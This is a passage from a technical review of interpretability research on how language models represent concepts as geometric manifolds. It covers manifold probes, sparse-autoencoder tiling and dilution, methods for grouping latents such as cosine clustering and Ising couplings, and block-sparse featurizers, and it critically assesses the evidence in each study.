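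Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested part of this on simulated activations. They added a random set of $k$ active noise features to one feature of interest, then applied TwoNN to the differences between paired activations. The estimated dimension rose with $k$, but the rank correlation was only 0.37. Because they measured paired differences, the result may not carry over exactly to a cloud of raw activations. In real language models, the estimated dimension of such differences was a weak predictor of how well steering works.

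Superposition can also distort comparisons between networks' raw activations. If two networks represent the same features but pack them into their coordinates differently, standard similarity measures give lower scores, even when the features remain fully recoverable. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives the size of this drop and reports that recovering the features with sparse autoencoders before comparing the networks restored the similarity.

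### Three ways to isolate a concept

To study one concept, a researcher needs to separate it from everything else. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes an activation as

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi),$$

where $z$ is the value of the concept, such as a year, $\phi(z)$ is its point on the manifold, and $\eta(\xi)$ is the contribution of everything else in the input.

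Bhalla and colleagues used templates, which are meant to keep $\xi$ fixed while the value in the slot changes. If the rest of the representation stays the same, the activations trace out $\phi$, shifted by a constant. But changing the value often changes other parts of the representation too. An age of 5 suggests school and an age of 85 suggests retirement, so the curve will include these associations.

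The template and the choice of values can also impose the shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "May", which is also a verb. If the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the activations for the months become more circular through the layers of a language model. The circle therefore depends partly on the context the researcher supplied.

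The colour selection in the 2025 study by Modell and colleagues is a clearer case. They found that an OpenAI text-embedding model arranges colour names in a loop, in the order of the colour wheel. But before plotting, they removed the names of low-saturation colours, including greys. Leaving out the greys can produce a ring, as in the earlier example of the bowl-shaped colour surface, so the loop could come from the selection.

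**Averaging** lets the context vary and takes the mean activation for each value. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z] = \phi(z) + \mathbb{E}[\eta(\xi) \mid z].$$

If context is independent of the concept, the last term is the same for every $z$ and the averages trace out $\phi$. Averaging also reduces noise. In the earlier example, noise of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates put two otherwise identical points 0.9 apart, and averaging 100 contexts per value would cut this to 0.09. But averaging leaves only one point per value, and seven points for the weekdays are too few for any nearest-neighbour estimate.

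Features are often not independent in natural text. For example, sentences about December mention snow more often than sentences about July. If a model represents the weather on a loop that follows the seasons, the average activations for the months will contain that loop, even if the model represents the months as twelve unrelated directions. More data won't remove this error, but using the same set of contexts for every month can reduce it.

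**Regression** uses labels to find the directions in which a concept varies. A linear probe fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w^\top x + b$ predicts the label. The probe ignores variation along other directions, and its single readout may fit the representation poorly. If dates lie evenly around a circle, for example, the best linear readout of the day number explains only $6/\pi^2$, or 61 per cent, of its variance, because the number jumps from 365 back to 1 at New Year.

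### The Manifold Probe

Modell proposes a probe that learns which functions of the label to predict. It has three steps.

1. Find a function $f(z)$ of the label and a linear readout $w^\top x + b$ of the activation that agree as closely as possible. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would give perfect agreement.
2. Repeat, requiring each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
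3. For each function $f_k$, use regression to find the direction $u_k$ in which activations move as $f_k$ changes. The estimated manifold is $\hat\phi(z) = \sum_k u_k f_k(z)$.

The method works because, for any fixed $w$, the best $f(z)$ is the average of $w^\top x + b$ over inputs with the value $z$. If $z$ and $\xi$ are independent, this average is $w^\top \phi(z)$ plus a constant, because the average of $\xi$ does not depend on $z$. With unlimited data, the functions are therefore combinations of the manifold's coordinates. For dates on a circle, the probe would find only a cosine and a sine of the angle.

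Modell builds each function from smooth curve segments and fits the function and its readout together by least squares, with one penalty on large weights in $w$ and another on sharp bends in the function. For fixed penalties, the best functions come from a single eigenvalue problem, so the fit cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum.

The paper fits the probe on half of the data and calculates $R^2$ on the other half, without a significance test. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean. To see how much each layer represents, Modell added functions until the test $R^2$ stayed below zero. Testing on held-out data protects against overfitting but not against a violation of independence, which affects both halves equally. Refitting the probe with shuffled labels would show what values of $R^2$ arise by chance, but it wouldn't detect a violation of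 independence either.

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2-7b with two data sets that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. One has 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other has 17,381 places in the United States. He ran the model on a short name for each item, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and recorded the activation at the name's last token in every layer.

The most predictable function of time was close to the release year itself. Further functions carried additional information. When Modell rotated the first five at layer 16, they separated the decades only roughly, with test $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44. For places, three functions were much more predictable than the rest, and the best of them was more predictable than latitude or longitude. Many of the 32 rotated functions at layer 16 picked out individual states. For both concepts, predictability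 rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

This is good evidence that more than a single timeline or a flat map can be read linearly from the model's activations. The number of useful functions measures the spanning dimension. The result isn't evidence about intrinsic dimension, because the probe describes time with one number and so returns a curve whatever the model does. Independence is also doubtful in these data. If songs make up a larger share of the recent works than of the old ones, the estimated time curve will include part of the difference between songs and books.

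To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added $100\,\hat\phi(z)$ to the activation at the end of a title and then asked the model for the release year. Here $z$ was a target year and $\hat\phi$ had three dimensions. Across 1,400 titles, this often raised the probability of an answer within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and was gone by layer 20. The addition hardly reduced the model's ability to answer with a year, except for targets in the 1950s.

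The experiment shows that the estimated directions influence the answer. The reported baseline is the unsteered model, so the results don't show whether following the curve works better than moving in a straight line from early to late years. Modell notes that the probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples for a large model. When fewer are available, he suggests first reducing the dimension of the activations with principal component analysis, which could discard part of the manifold.

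### Why similar values should be close along the manifold

If a method isolates $\phi$, we can ask what distances on the manifold mean. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as years, where the distance is the number of years between two dates. They give a theorem relating this distance to length along the manifold.

The theorem assumes that the representation is continuous and one-to-one, and that cosine similarity falls smoothly with distance for nearby values. In symbols, if $d$ is the distance between $z$ and $z'$, then for small $d$

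$$\cos\bigl(\phi(z), \phi(z')\bigr) = g(d^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

The representations have length 1, so

$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z')\rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Two values a small distance $d$ apart therefore have representations $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ apart. Adding up these short steps shows that length along the manifold is proportional to distance between values, even when the straight-line distance isn't. For example, if neighbouring years have a cosine similarity of 0.995, each year adds 0.1 to the length of the curve, and a century adds 10. Two points on a sphere of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the curve has to bend a lot to fit.

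Modell and colleagues estimated lengths along the manifold by joining each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the graph. For dates in the OpenAI embeddings, these lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with distance around the calendar. The evidence for a similar match was weaker for colours. In GPT-2 small, twentieth-century years were almost perfectly ordered along the curve, but the lengths didn't match the number of years between them. The lengths instead had a correlation of 0.99 with distance on the scale $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out.

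A model may well separate recent years more than distant ones, but the team chose this scale after the first one failed, which makes the result less convincing. A better test would be to fix the formula in advance and try it on models with other release dates. The team also usually had to project activations onto a few components before any simple distance fitted, and the discarded components often had clear structure too, so the distances a model uses are probably richer than the ones the team tested.

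The theorem doesn't explain why nearby values have similar representations. Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation based on word statistics. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them. The researchers proved that in word embeddings, which are vectors learned from these counts, such a pattern produces a closed curve for months and an open, rippled curve for historical years. The predicted curves also closely match the internal representations of large language models.

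### Can separate features form an ordered circle?

The explanation from word statistics raises the possibility that a circle reflects correlations between twelve separate features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests this in a small network whose features are known. Prieto and colleagues, who wrote the paper, took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out common words like "the". They described each chunk of text by a list $f$ of 10,000 ones and zeros, recording which words appear in it. An autoencoder then compressed the list to $m$ numbers and tried to rebuild it:

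$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

Every word is a feature that is either on or off, and column $w_i$ of $W$ is its one direction. The input to the ReLU for word $i$ is

$$\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i.$$

The sum in the middle is interference from other words. If two words often appear together, overlapping directions help to rebuild both. Given "Christmas" alone, the autoencoder returned about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the chunks that contained "Christmas", interference from other words such as "December" brought the value closer to 1. In the standard account of superposition, by contrast, interference is noise that a network has to keep small.

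With $m = 1{,}000$, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when plotted on their first two principal components. The same analysis of the original ones and zeros, before any training, also gave a circle. An ordered circle can therefore arise without a multi-dimensional feature. The months were twelve separate words in the input, and the network represented each with a single direction. These directions formed a circle because of which words occur together.

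The circle also depends on how much the network has to compress. In a simulation with twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle, the feature directions formed a circle when $m$ was below 6. They formed pairs pointing in opposite directions when $m$ was from 6 to 10, and were perpendicular when $m$ was 12. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements that use correlations, because storing $n$ features separately requires a total squared weight of about $n$, while projecting them onto $m$ shared directions requires only $m$.

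A network can arrange features meaningfully without representing each one well. Prieto and colleagues found that words still clustered by meaning when the autoencoder explained less than 30 per cent of their variance.

They suggest checking whether a structure matches the correlations in the data. A match would point to separate features. For the months of the year, that check has to include correlations with other words. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia counts, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order (the plot leaves out "May"). Words like "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to recover the circle.

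Circles can also arise when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with every pair appearing only once. The network represented each number by sines and cosines, which form circles when plotted together. When the team kept only the sine and cosine directions and replaced the rest with their average, the network was still 94 per cent accurate. Removing only the sines and cosines reduced accuracy to 3 per cent, so the network was using the circles to do the addition.

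Both explanations could apply to months in a language model. Their correlations favour a circle, but that doesn't rule out that the model also computes with it. To test whether the model needs the circle, researchers could remove its plane while the model answers questions such as "which month comes five months after November?" Removing that plane would have to do more damage than removing other planes with similar variance.

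## Can manifolds be found by grouping sparse autoencoder latents?

To use templates, averages or probes, a researcher must already know which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn without labels, so they might reveal shapes that no one thought to check for. Each SAE latent has only one direction, so it takes several latents to represent a curved feature. A researcher who knew which latents belonged together could set all the others to zero and look at the shape that remains. Finding the right group among tens of thousands of latents is hard.

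### Why one circle takes many latents

Suppose the activations lie on a circle centred on the origin. Two directions span the circle's plane, but latents can't be negative, so two latents can reconstruct only the arc between their directions. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct the whole circle.

Adding more latents makes the sparsity penalty smaller. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty). If $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions, an exact reconstruction uses the two nearest to each point, and their values add up on average to

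$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

This approaches 1, the lowest possible value, as $n$ grows. Other SAEs limit how many latents can be active. With only one active latent per point, the reconstruction error also falls as $n$ grows.

| Latents on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Average sum of values, exact reconstruction | Average squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 | 18% |
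| 8 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.006 | 0.6% |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents, each active on a short arc, a pattern called tiling. Engels and colleagues also saw tiling with ten latents. With only two, their SAE had to use its constant offset to shift the circle, and both latents were active on every point.

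Tiling was much weaker when the points also varied in distance from the origin. Michaud and colleagues sampled points at distances between 0.5 and 2, and the loss stopped improving at about $2d$ latents, where $d$ is the spanning dimension. For a circle, that is the four-latent solution. This is probably because a ReLU latent needs a threshold to cover a short arc, and a threshold that suits points at distance 1 is wrong for points at distance 2. A TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, depends less on thresholds, so the result may not apply to it.

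### Can common manifolds crowd out rare features?

If an SAE can always lower its loss by tiling a common manifold more finely, it may never get round to rare features. Michaud and colleagues adapted a model of neural network scaling by Brill to find out when this happens. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the features so as to minimise

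$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it with $n_i$ latents. A simple on/off feature needs one latent, and further latents don't help. If every feature were like that, an SAE with $N$ latents would learn the $N$ most common ones.

Now let frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let every feature be a manifold whose loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent lowers the total loss equally wherever it goes, which gives

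$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the exponent is below $-1$ and the most common features take a fixed share of the latents, however large the SAE is, so the number of features learned grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE ten times as large learns five times as many features.

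A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, with $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

It is unclear whether real SAEs are in this harmful regime. On hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the team measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, which is low enough for the regime to occur. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, which they took to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own model the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and the harmful regime would not arise. Tiling also changes how often latents fire, so latent frequencies are a poor guide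 to feature frequencies anyway.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling directly. Few Gemma Scope latents had a nearest neighbour with an extremely similar decoder direction. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the SAE they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens. This is evidence against thousands of latents crowding onto one low-dimensional manifold. It doesn't rule out modest tiling, because twelve latents spaced evenly around a circle have neighbouring cosines of only 0.87. They consider the experiment with varying lengths the strongest argument that manifolds don't harm scaling, but leave the question open.

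### Clustering decoder directions

Engels and colleagues based a search method on tiling. If many latents tile one two-dimensional feature, neighbouring latents should point in similar directions, while latents for unrelated features should be nearly perpendicular. Their method has three steps.

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions and group the latents into clusters.
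2. For each cluster, run many activations through the SAE, keep those that activate at least one latent in the cluster, and reconstruct them with every other latent set to zero.
3. Project the reconstructions onto their principal components and look for a shape, by eye or with a score for irreducibility.

They first tried this on synthetic points from two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Almost every live latent in a 64-latent SAE aligned with one of the two planes, and clustering the latents recovered both circles almost exactly.

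In GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500. Three of these showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. Mistral 7B's SAE had 65,536 latents, too many for the same algorithm, so they joined each latent to its two closest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters and again found days and months, with "winter" between December and January.

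A long search would be very unlikely to turn up the months in calendar order by chance, because twelve points can be arranged around a ring in about 20 million orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same. The seven weekdays have only 360 possible orders, so their circle alone would be weaker evidence. These counts don't rule out the previous section's explanation, that correlations in the data arrange separate features in an ordered circle.

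The reconstruction step can't settle this either. If seven latents each fire for a different day of the week and never together, the reconstructed cloud is seven rays, and the "circle" is the arrangement of the seven decoder directions. The GPT-2 circles do look more like cones, with intensity along the first principal component and the ring in the second and third.

Engels and colleagues found no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features in Mistral. They don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are missed by the clustering. A similarity threshold that is too low merges all the latents into one cluster, and one that is too high leaves each latent on its own, but the weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between. Engels and colleagues suggest linking latents when either their directions or their activity patterns are similar.

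### Grouping latents that are active together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped latents by activity and then checked whether latents in the same group also had similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 fired within each block of 256 tokens. They tried five measures of co-activation. Here $a$ is the number of blocks where both latents fire, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers where only one does, and $d$ is the number where neither does. The table applies each measure to two latents that each fire in 100 of 10,000 blocks.

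| Measure | Formula | Together in 50 blocks | Together in 1 (chance) | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | $a/(a+b+c)$ | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Dice | $2a/(2a+b+c)$ | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Overlap | $a/(a+\min(b,c))$ | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Simple matching | $(a+d)/(a+b+c+d)$ | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$ | 0.49 | 0 | −0.01 |

Simple matching is nearly useless for rare latents, because any two of them are inactive on almost every input and therefore score as similar. None of the five measures clearly separates latents that exclude each other from latents that are unrelated.

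When Li and colleagues divided the latents into two groups, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English text was split between a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers. Grouping by phi gave the best match to grouping by decoder cosine. The match was 954 standard deviations above chance, which they estimated by shuffling the cosine labels. A classifier that predicted a latent's group from its direction did 74 standard deviations better than one given random directions.

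These numbers are evidence that activity and direction are related, but the relation is not necessarily strong, because with thousands of latents even a slight one would be many standard deviations from chance. The groups also correspond to topics rather than manifolds. "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents may never fire on the same token, but they often fire in the same 256-token block, for example in a timetable. Counting by block can therefore group the latents that tile one manifold, but it also includes other latents related to timetables.

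### Capture, shattering and dilution

How latents co-activate depends on how an SAE divides a manifold among them. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three cases. In compact capture, one small group $S$ reconstructs the whole manifold:

$$\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i \Bigr\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold}, \qquad |S| \le k.$$

Here $k$ is the manifold's spanning dimension. In shattering, each latent is active only in its own region of the manifold, as with one latent per weekday. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold.

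| | Latents in the group | Active at one point | Typical relation between two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About $k$ | The whole group | Fire together |
| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | One or a few | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | Several, overlapping | Some of each |

The limit of $k$ latents is too strict for an SAE whose latents can't be negative. A circle centred on the origin has $k = 2$ but needs at least three such latents. In the four-latent solution, latents pointing in opposite directions never fire together, while perpendicular ones often do. The four latents span only the plane, but this mix of pairs that fire together and pairs that don't resembles dilution.

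Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture follows from a good reconstruction under certain conditions, including that $k$ decoder directions span exactly the manifold's subspace and that no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. For a circle, that limit is one third. A circle tiled by eight latents breaks the second condition, since neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.71. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised one, so it describes what a well-arranged dictionary could do but doesn't predict what training will produce.

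An SAE can also store points and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few of them. Such an SAE can't separate concepts in superposition. If two circles are active at once, each stored point represents one combination of positions, so covering ten positions on each circle takes 100 points, whereas ordinary latents can cover them with 20 directions. The stored points cover the whole cloud of activations, and no subset of them traces a single concept.

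### Direct couplings instead of raw co-activation

Two latents can fire together because they represent the same manifold or because their topics occur together. To tell these apart, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr).$$

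The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires, so a latent that is nearly always active doesn't appear related to everything. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the relation between two latents with all the others held fixed. To be exact, it is a quarter of the logarithm of their odds ratio:

$$J_{ij} = \frac14 \log \frac{p(\text{both on})\;p(\text{both off})}{p(\text{only } i \text{ on})\;p(\text{only } j \text{ on})}.$$

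Suppose a "weather" latent is active on 10 per cent of tokens. A "snow" latent and an "umbrella" latent each fire on half of those tokens and on 1 per cent of the rest, independently of each other in both cases. Snow and umbrella then fire together about seven times as often as they would if they were independent overall. But their coupling is zero, because once we know whether the weather latent is active, snow gives no further information about umbrella.

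This works only if a latent in the Ising model represents the topic. If the SAE had no weather latent, the Ising model would have to fit the association between snow and umbrella as a direct coupling. The Ising model removes indirect associations only when they pass through latents it includes.

Negative couplings are hard to measure for rare latents. If two unrelated latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they fire together by chance about once in 100 million tokens, so finding no overlap in 10 million tokens is uninformative. The coupling is easier to measure if a third latent marks the relevant tokens. For example, on tokens where a latent for any weekday fires, the "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents clearly exclude each other.

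To estimate the couplings, Bhalla and colleagues predict each latent's activity from that of the others, with a penalty that limits weakly supported couplings. They then use an algorithm to look for communities, which are groups of strongly coupled latents. The algorithm ignores the couplings' signs, so latents that exclude each other can still form a group. Finally, they check whether a few principal components explain most of the group's activity. A full model of 32,768 latents has about 537 million couplings, so data and computation are a constraint.

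### A test on 48 known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents.

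One experiment measured how much of each manifold's variance could be reconstructed from the few latents whose directions best explained it. The score was highest with about four active latents. When fewer were active, latents were shared by several unrelated manifolds, and when more were active, many redundant latents fired at each point. Four active latents probably don't capture the manifolds fully, because four of these manifolds together span 10 or 11 dimensions on average and would need at least that many active latents.

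The couplings formed clear blocks matching the true manifolds when about 8 to 16 latents were active. Reconstructing from the groups the method found, without using the true labels, recovered the shapes of all eight manifold types.

This is a good result, but the conditions were easy. The manifolds had equal sizes and occurred equally often, and the active ones were chosen independently, so there were no topics to confuse with manifolds. There was also no superposition in the sense of the additive mixture model, because the spanning dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to 126, which fits within 128. A language model would be much harder in each of these respects.

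### What SAEs do with manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. The standard kind has an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. TopK fixes the number of active latents for each input, while BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested groups. They kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

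Bhalla and colleagues used the template prompts described earlier. On average over concepts and SAEs, the reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the manifold's spanning dimension, and then levelled off. The group of latents for one manifold was often about ten times as large as that dimension. The team concludes that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

The evidence that more than two or three latents are needed is convincing, but exactly how many more is uncertain. Each manifold's own contribution could be scored in the synthetic data, but only the complete activation was available in Llama, so some of the extra latents there may represent things that the model associates with each value.

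Individual latents fit the description of dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company where the team works, gives an example from the temperature manifold, where a latent labelled as cold weather fires at one end and one labelled as extreme heat fires at the other. On the year manifold, most of the SAEs learned some latents that fire once every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that track the decade. The last-digit latents aren't tiles in the simple sense, because each is active at many separate places along the curve. Someone looking at one alone could easily mistake it for a digit detector with no connection to time.

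SAEs varied in how they divided the same manifold. Their activity on inputs from one manifold matched well, even though their decoder directions matched poorly. This supports the idea that the manifold's shape is more stable than the latents, although some agreement is inevitable when all the SAEs reconstruct the same activations accurately.

### Why did cosine clustering find the weekdays?

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of whether two latents belong together: decoder cosine, the conditional probability that one fires given that the other does, the correlation between their values, pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of how much more often they fire together than chance predicts), and Ising coupling. They took the top three latents for each of three known manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature) and looked for high similarity within a manifold and low similarity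 between manifolds. Ising coupling and conditional probability separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and correlation failed to separate them.

The comparison covers only nine latents, which give nine pairs within a manifold and 27 between manifolds, and the team judged the result from plots of the similarities. It doesn't show how any measure performs when the right three latents must be found among 32,768. It also doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the effort, since a simple conditional probability did about as well.

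The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. In the reconstruction tests, the team selected latents one at a time, always taking the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance. This favours directions at wide angles to each other. If the team chose the top three latents the same way, the selection partly explains the low cosines within a manifold.

Engels and colleagues' clustering also had a weaker requirement for cosine similarity. Each latent only has to resemble its neighbours for a ring to form a connected set. Seven evenly spaced latents on a flat circle have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours and $-0.90$ with the latents farthest away. A threshold of 0.5 links neighbours and so joins all seven, although most pairs are dissimilar. If the seven latents instead lie on a cone, each 30 degrees from its axis, even the farthest pair has a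 cosine of 0.52.

Weekdays and months also suit the method because they take only a few separate values. An SAE can reconstruct each weekday with a single latent of its own, whatever the length of the weekday's vector. A continuous concept with varying intensity might instead get the four-latent solution, whose directions are perpendicular or opposite. Cosine clustering would miss that concept, so the two results are compatible. Decoder cosine carries some information, since latents with similar directions tended to fire together more often, as Li and colleagues also found. But clustering by cosine finds only manifolds that an SAE has covered with closely spaced latents, which could explain why Engels and colleagues found so few.

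Bhalla and colleagues then ran the Ising method without labels on a BatchTopK SAE from Llama. Temperature, colour and political bias, three of the nine concepts for which they had prepared data, emerged as communities. Another community seemed to represent degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text, but it may instead reflect words that tend to occur together in scientific papers. New prompts that vary the degree of uncertainty while keeping the topic fixed would be a good test.

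The method also works worst under dilution, which is the regime trained SAEs are in, according to the team's own evidence. Capture and shattering produce clear communities because the couplings within a group mostly have the same sign, but dilution mixes the signs and blurs the boundaries. Latents shared by several manifolds make this worse because they link groups that should be separate. Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after training "possible but unreliable" and describe it as a workaround. Goodfire doesn't expect it to be the most efficient approach and is working on architectures that look for manifolds during training.

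## Can subspaces be learned directly instead of grouped afterwards?

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) isn't trained to keep the latents of one manifold together, so researchers have to regroup them after training. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) build the groups in from the start with a block-sparse featurizer (BSF), which learns small subspaces called blocks and limits how many can be active at once.

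### How a block-sparse featurizer works

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into $G$ blocks of $b$ numbers each. The decoder then uses only the $k$ blocks with the largest norms:

$$z_g = E_g x + c_g, \qquad \hat x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ blocks with the largest } \lVert z_g \rVert.$$

The columns of $D_g$ are the $b$ directions of block $g$. With $b = 1$, the model is almost a TopK SAE, except that the coordinates can be negative. Negative coordinates let a block with two directions cover a whole circle centred on the origin, which two ordinary latents can't do.

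The norm of $z_g$ measures how strongly a concept is present, and the position of $z_g$ inside the block shows which value the concept takes. Rotating a block's directions doesn't change the reconstruction, so individual coordinates have no meaning on their own. Fel and colleagues therefore look at the principal components of each block's output.

The formula above describes the "vanilla" variant. In the Grassmannian variant, the directions within a block are perpendicular and also serve as the encoder, up to one learned scale. The Group Lasso variant shrinks the norm of every block by a learned threshold and sets blocks with norms below that threshold to zero, so $k$ is not fixed.

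All three variants assume that an activation is a sum of a few concepts, each fitting in a flat subspace of at most $b$ dimensions. They assume nothing about the shape inside each block, which could be a circle, a filled disc or three unrelated lines. A concept that spans more than $b$ dimensions has to occupy several blocks.

### Do blocks recover known manifolds?

Fel and colleagues tested BSFs on 128 synthetic concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four concepts, without noise. The concepts' spanning dimensions add up to about 237, more than the space's 128, so this test includes superposition, unlike the earlier one with 48 manifolds. For each concept, the team found the block whose activity best predicted the concept's presence and measured how much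 of the concept's variance that block reconstructed ($R^2$).

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently ran a similar test on the Grassmannian variant. They added a version in which some concepts tend to occur together, and also tried grouping an SAE's latents after training.

| Method | Original test | Follow-up, independent concepts | Follow-up, correlated concepts |
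|---|---|---|---|
| BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE, latents grouped after training | – | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| SAE | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The BSF did best in both studies. Grouping afterwards came fairly close when concepts were independent but did worse when they were correlated, because its statistics make it hard to tell one manifold from two concepts that co-occur.

The original scores are probably higher than one would get in practice, because Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best setting. The follow-up used three-dimensional blocks and set $k$ to 4, the true number of active concepts, which is unknown for a real network. With $k = 8$, every concept was split across several blocks.

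Even with $k = 4$, some concepts split across two blocks. The two blocks were nearly perpendicular, so each held some of the concept's directions instead of a region of the manifold. Changing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 didn't prevent this. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't fully understand the cause, but they reduced the splitting with a rule they call Tournament Top-K. If two blocks with overlapping directions both respond strongly to an input, only the stronger one stays active. If their overlap later becomes large, the block that was stronger more often permanently takes precedence. The rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated synthetic data.

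The opposite error also occurred, with up to three one-dimensional concepts merging into one three-dimensional block. To fix this, Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but all four of their selection rules failed. Comparing plain norms selected the large blocks too often, and correcting for size selected the one-dimensional blocks too often. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension didn't work, and neither did replacing top-$k$ selection with a JumpReLU design. A good assignment of concepts to blocks would have had a lower loss, but training couldn't reach it because moving a concept to another block first raises the loss.

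### Do blocks give a shorter description?

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error can't determine the right block size. Fel and colleagues instead estimate how many bits it takes to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D).$$

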